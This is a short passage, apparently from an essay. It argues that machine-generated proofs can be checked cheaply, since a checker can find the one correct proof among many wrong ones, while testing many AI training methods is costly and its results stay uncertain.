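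All these problems had exact statements, and a proof is either right or wrong. If a model writes a thousand wrong proofs and one correct one, a checker can easily find the correct one, and the result is a theorem. A company that tries a thousand new training methods has to pay for a thousand training runs, and may still not know whether the best result was luck.
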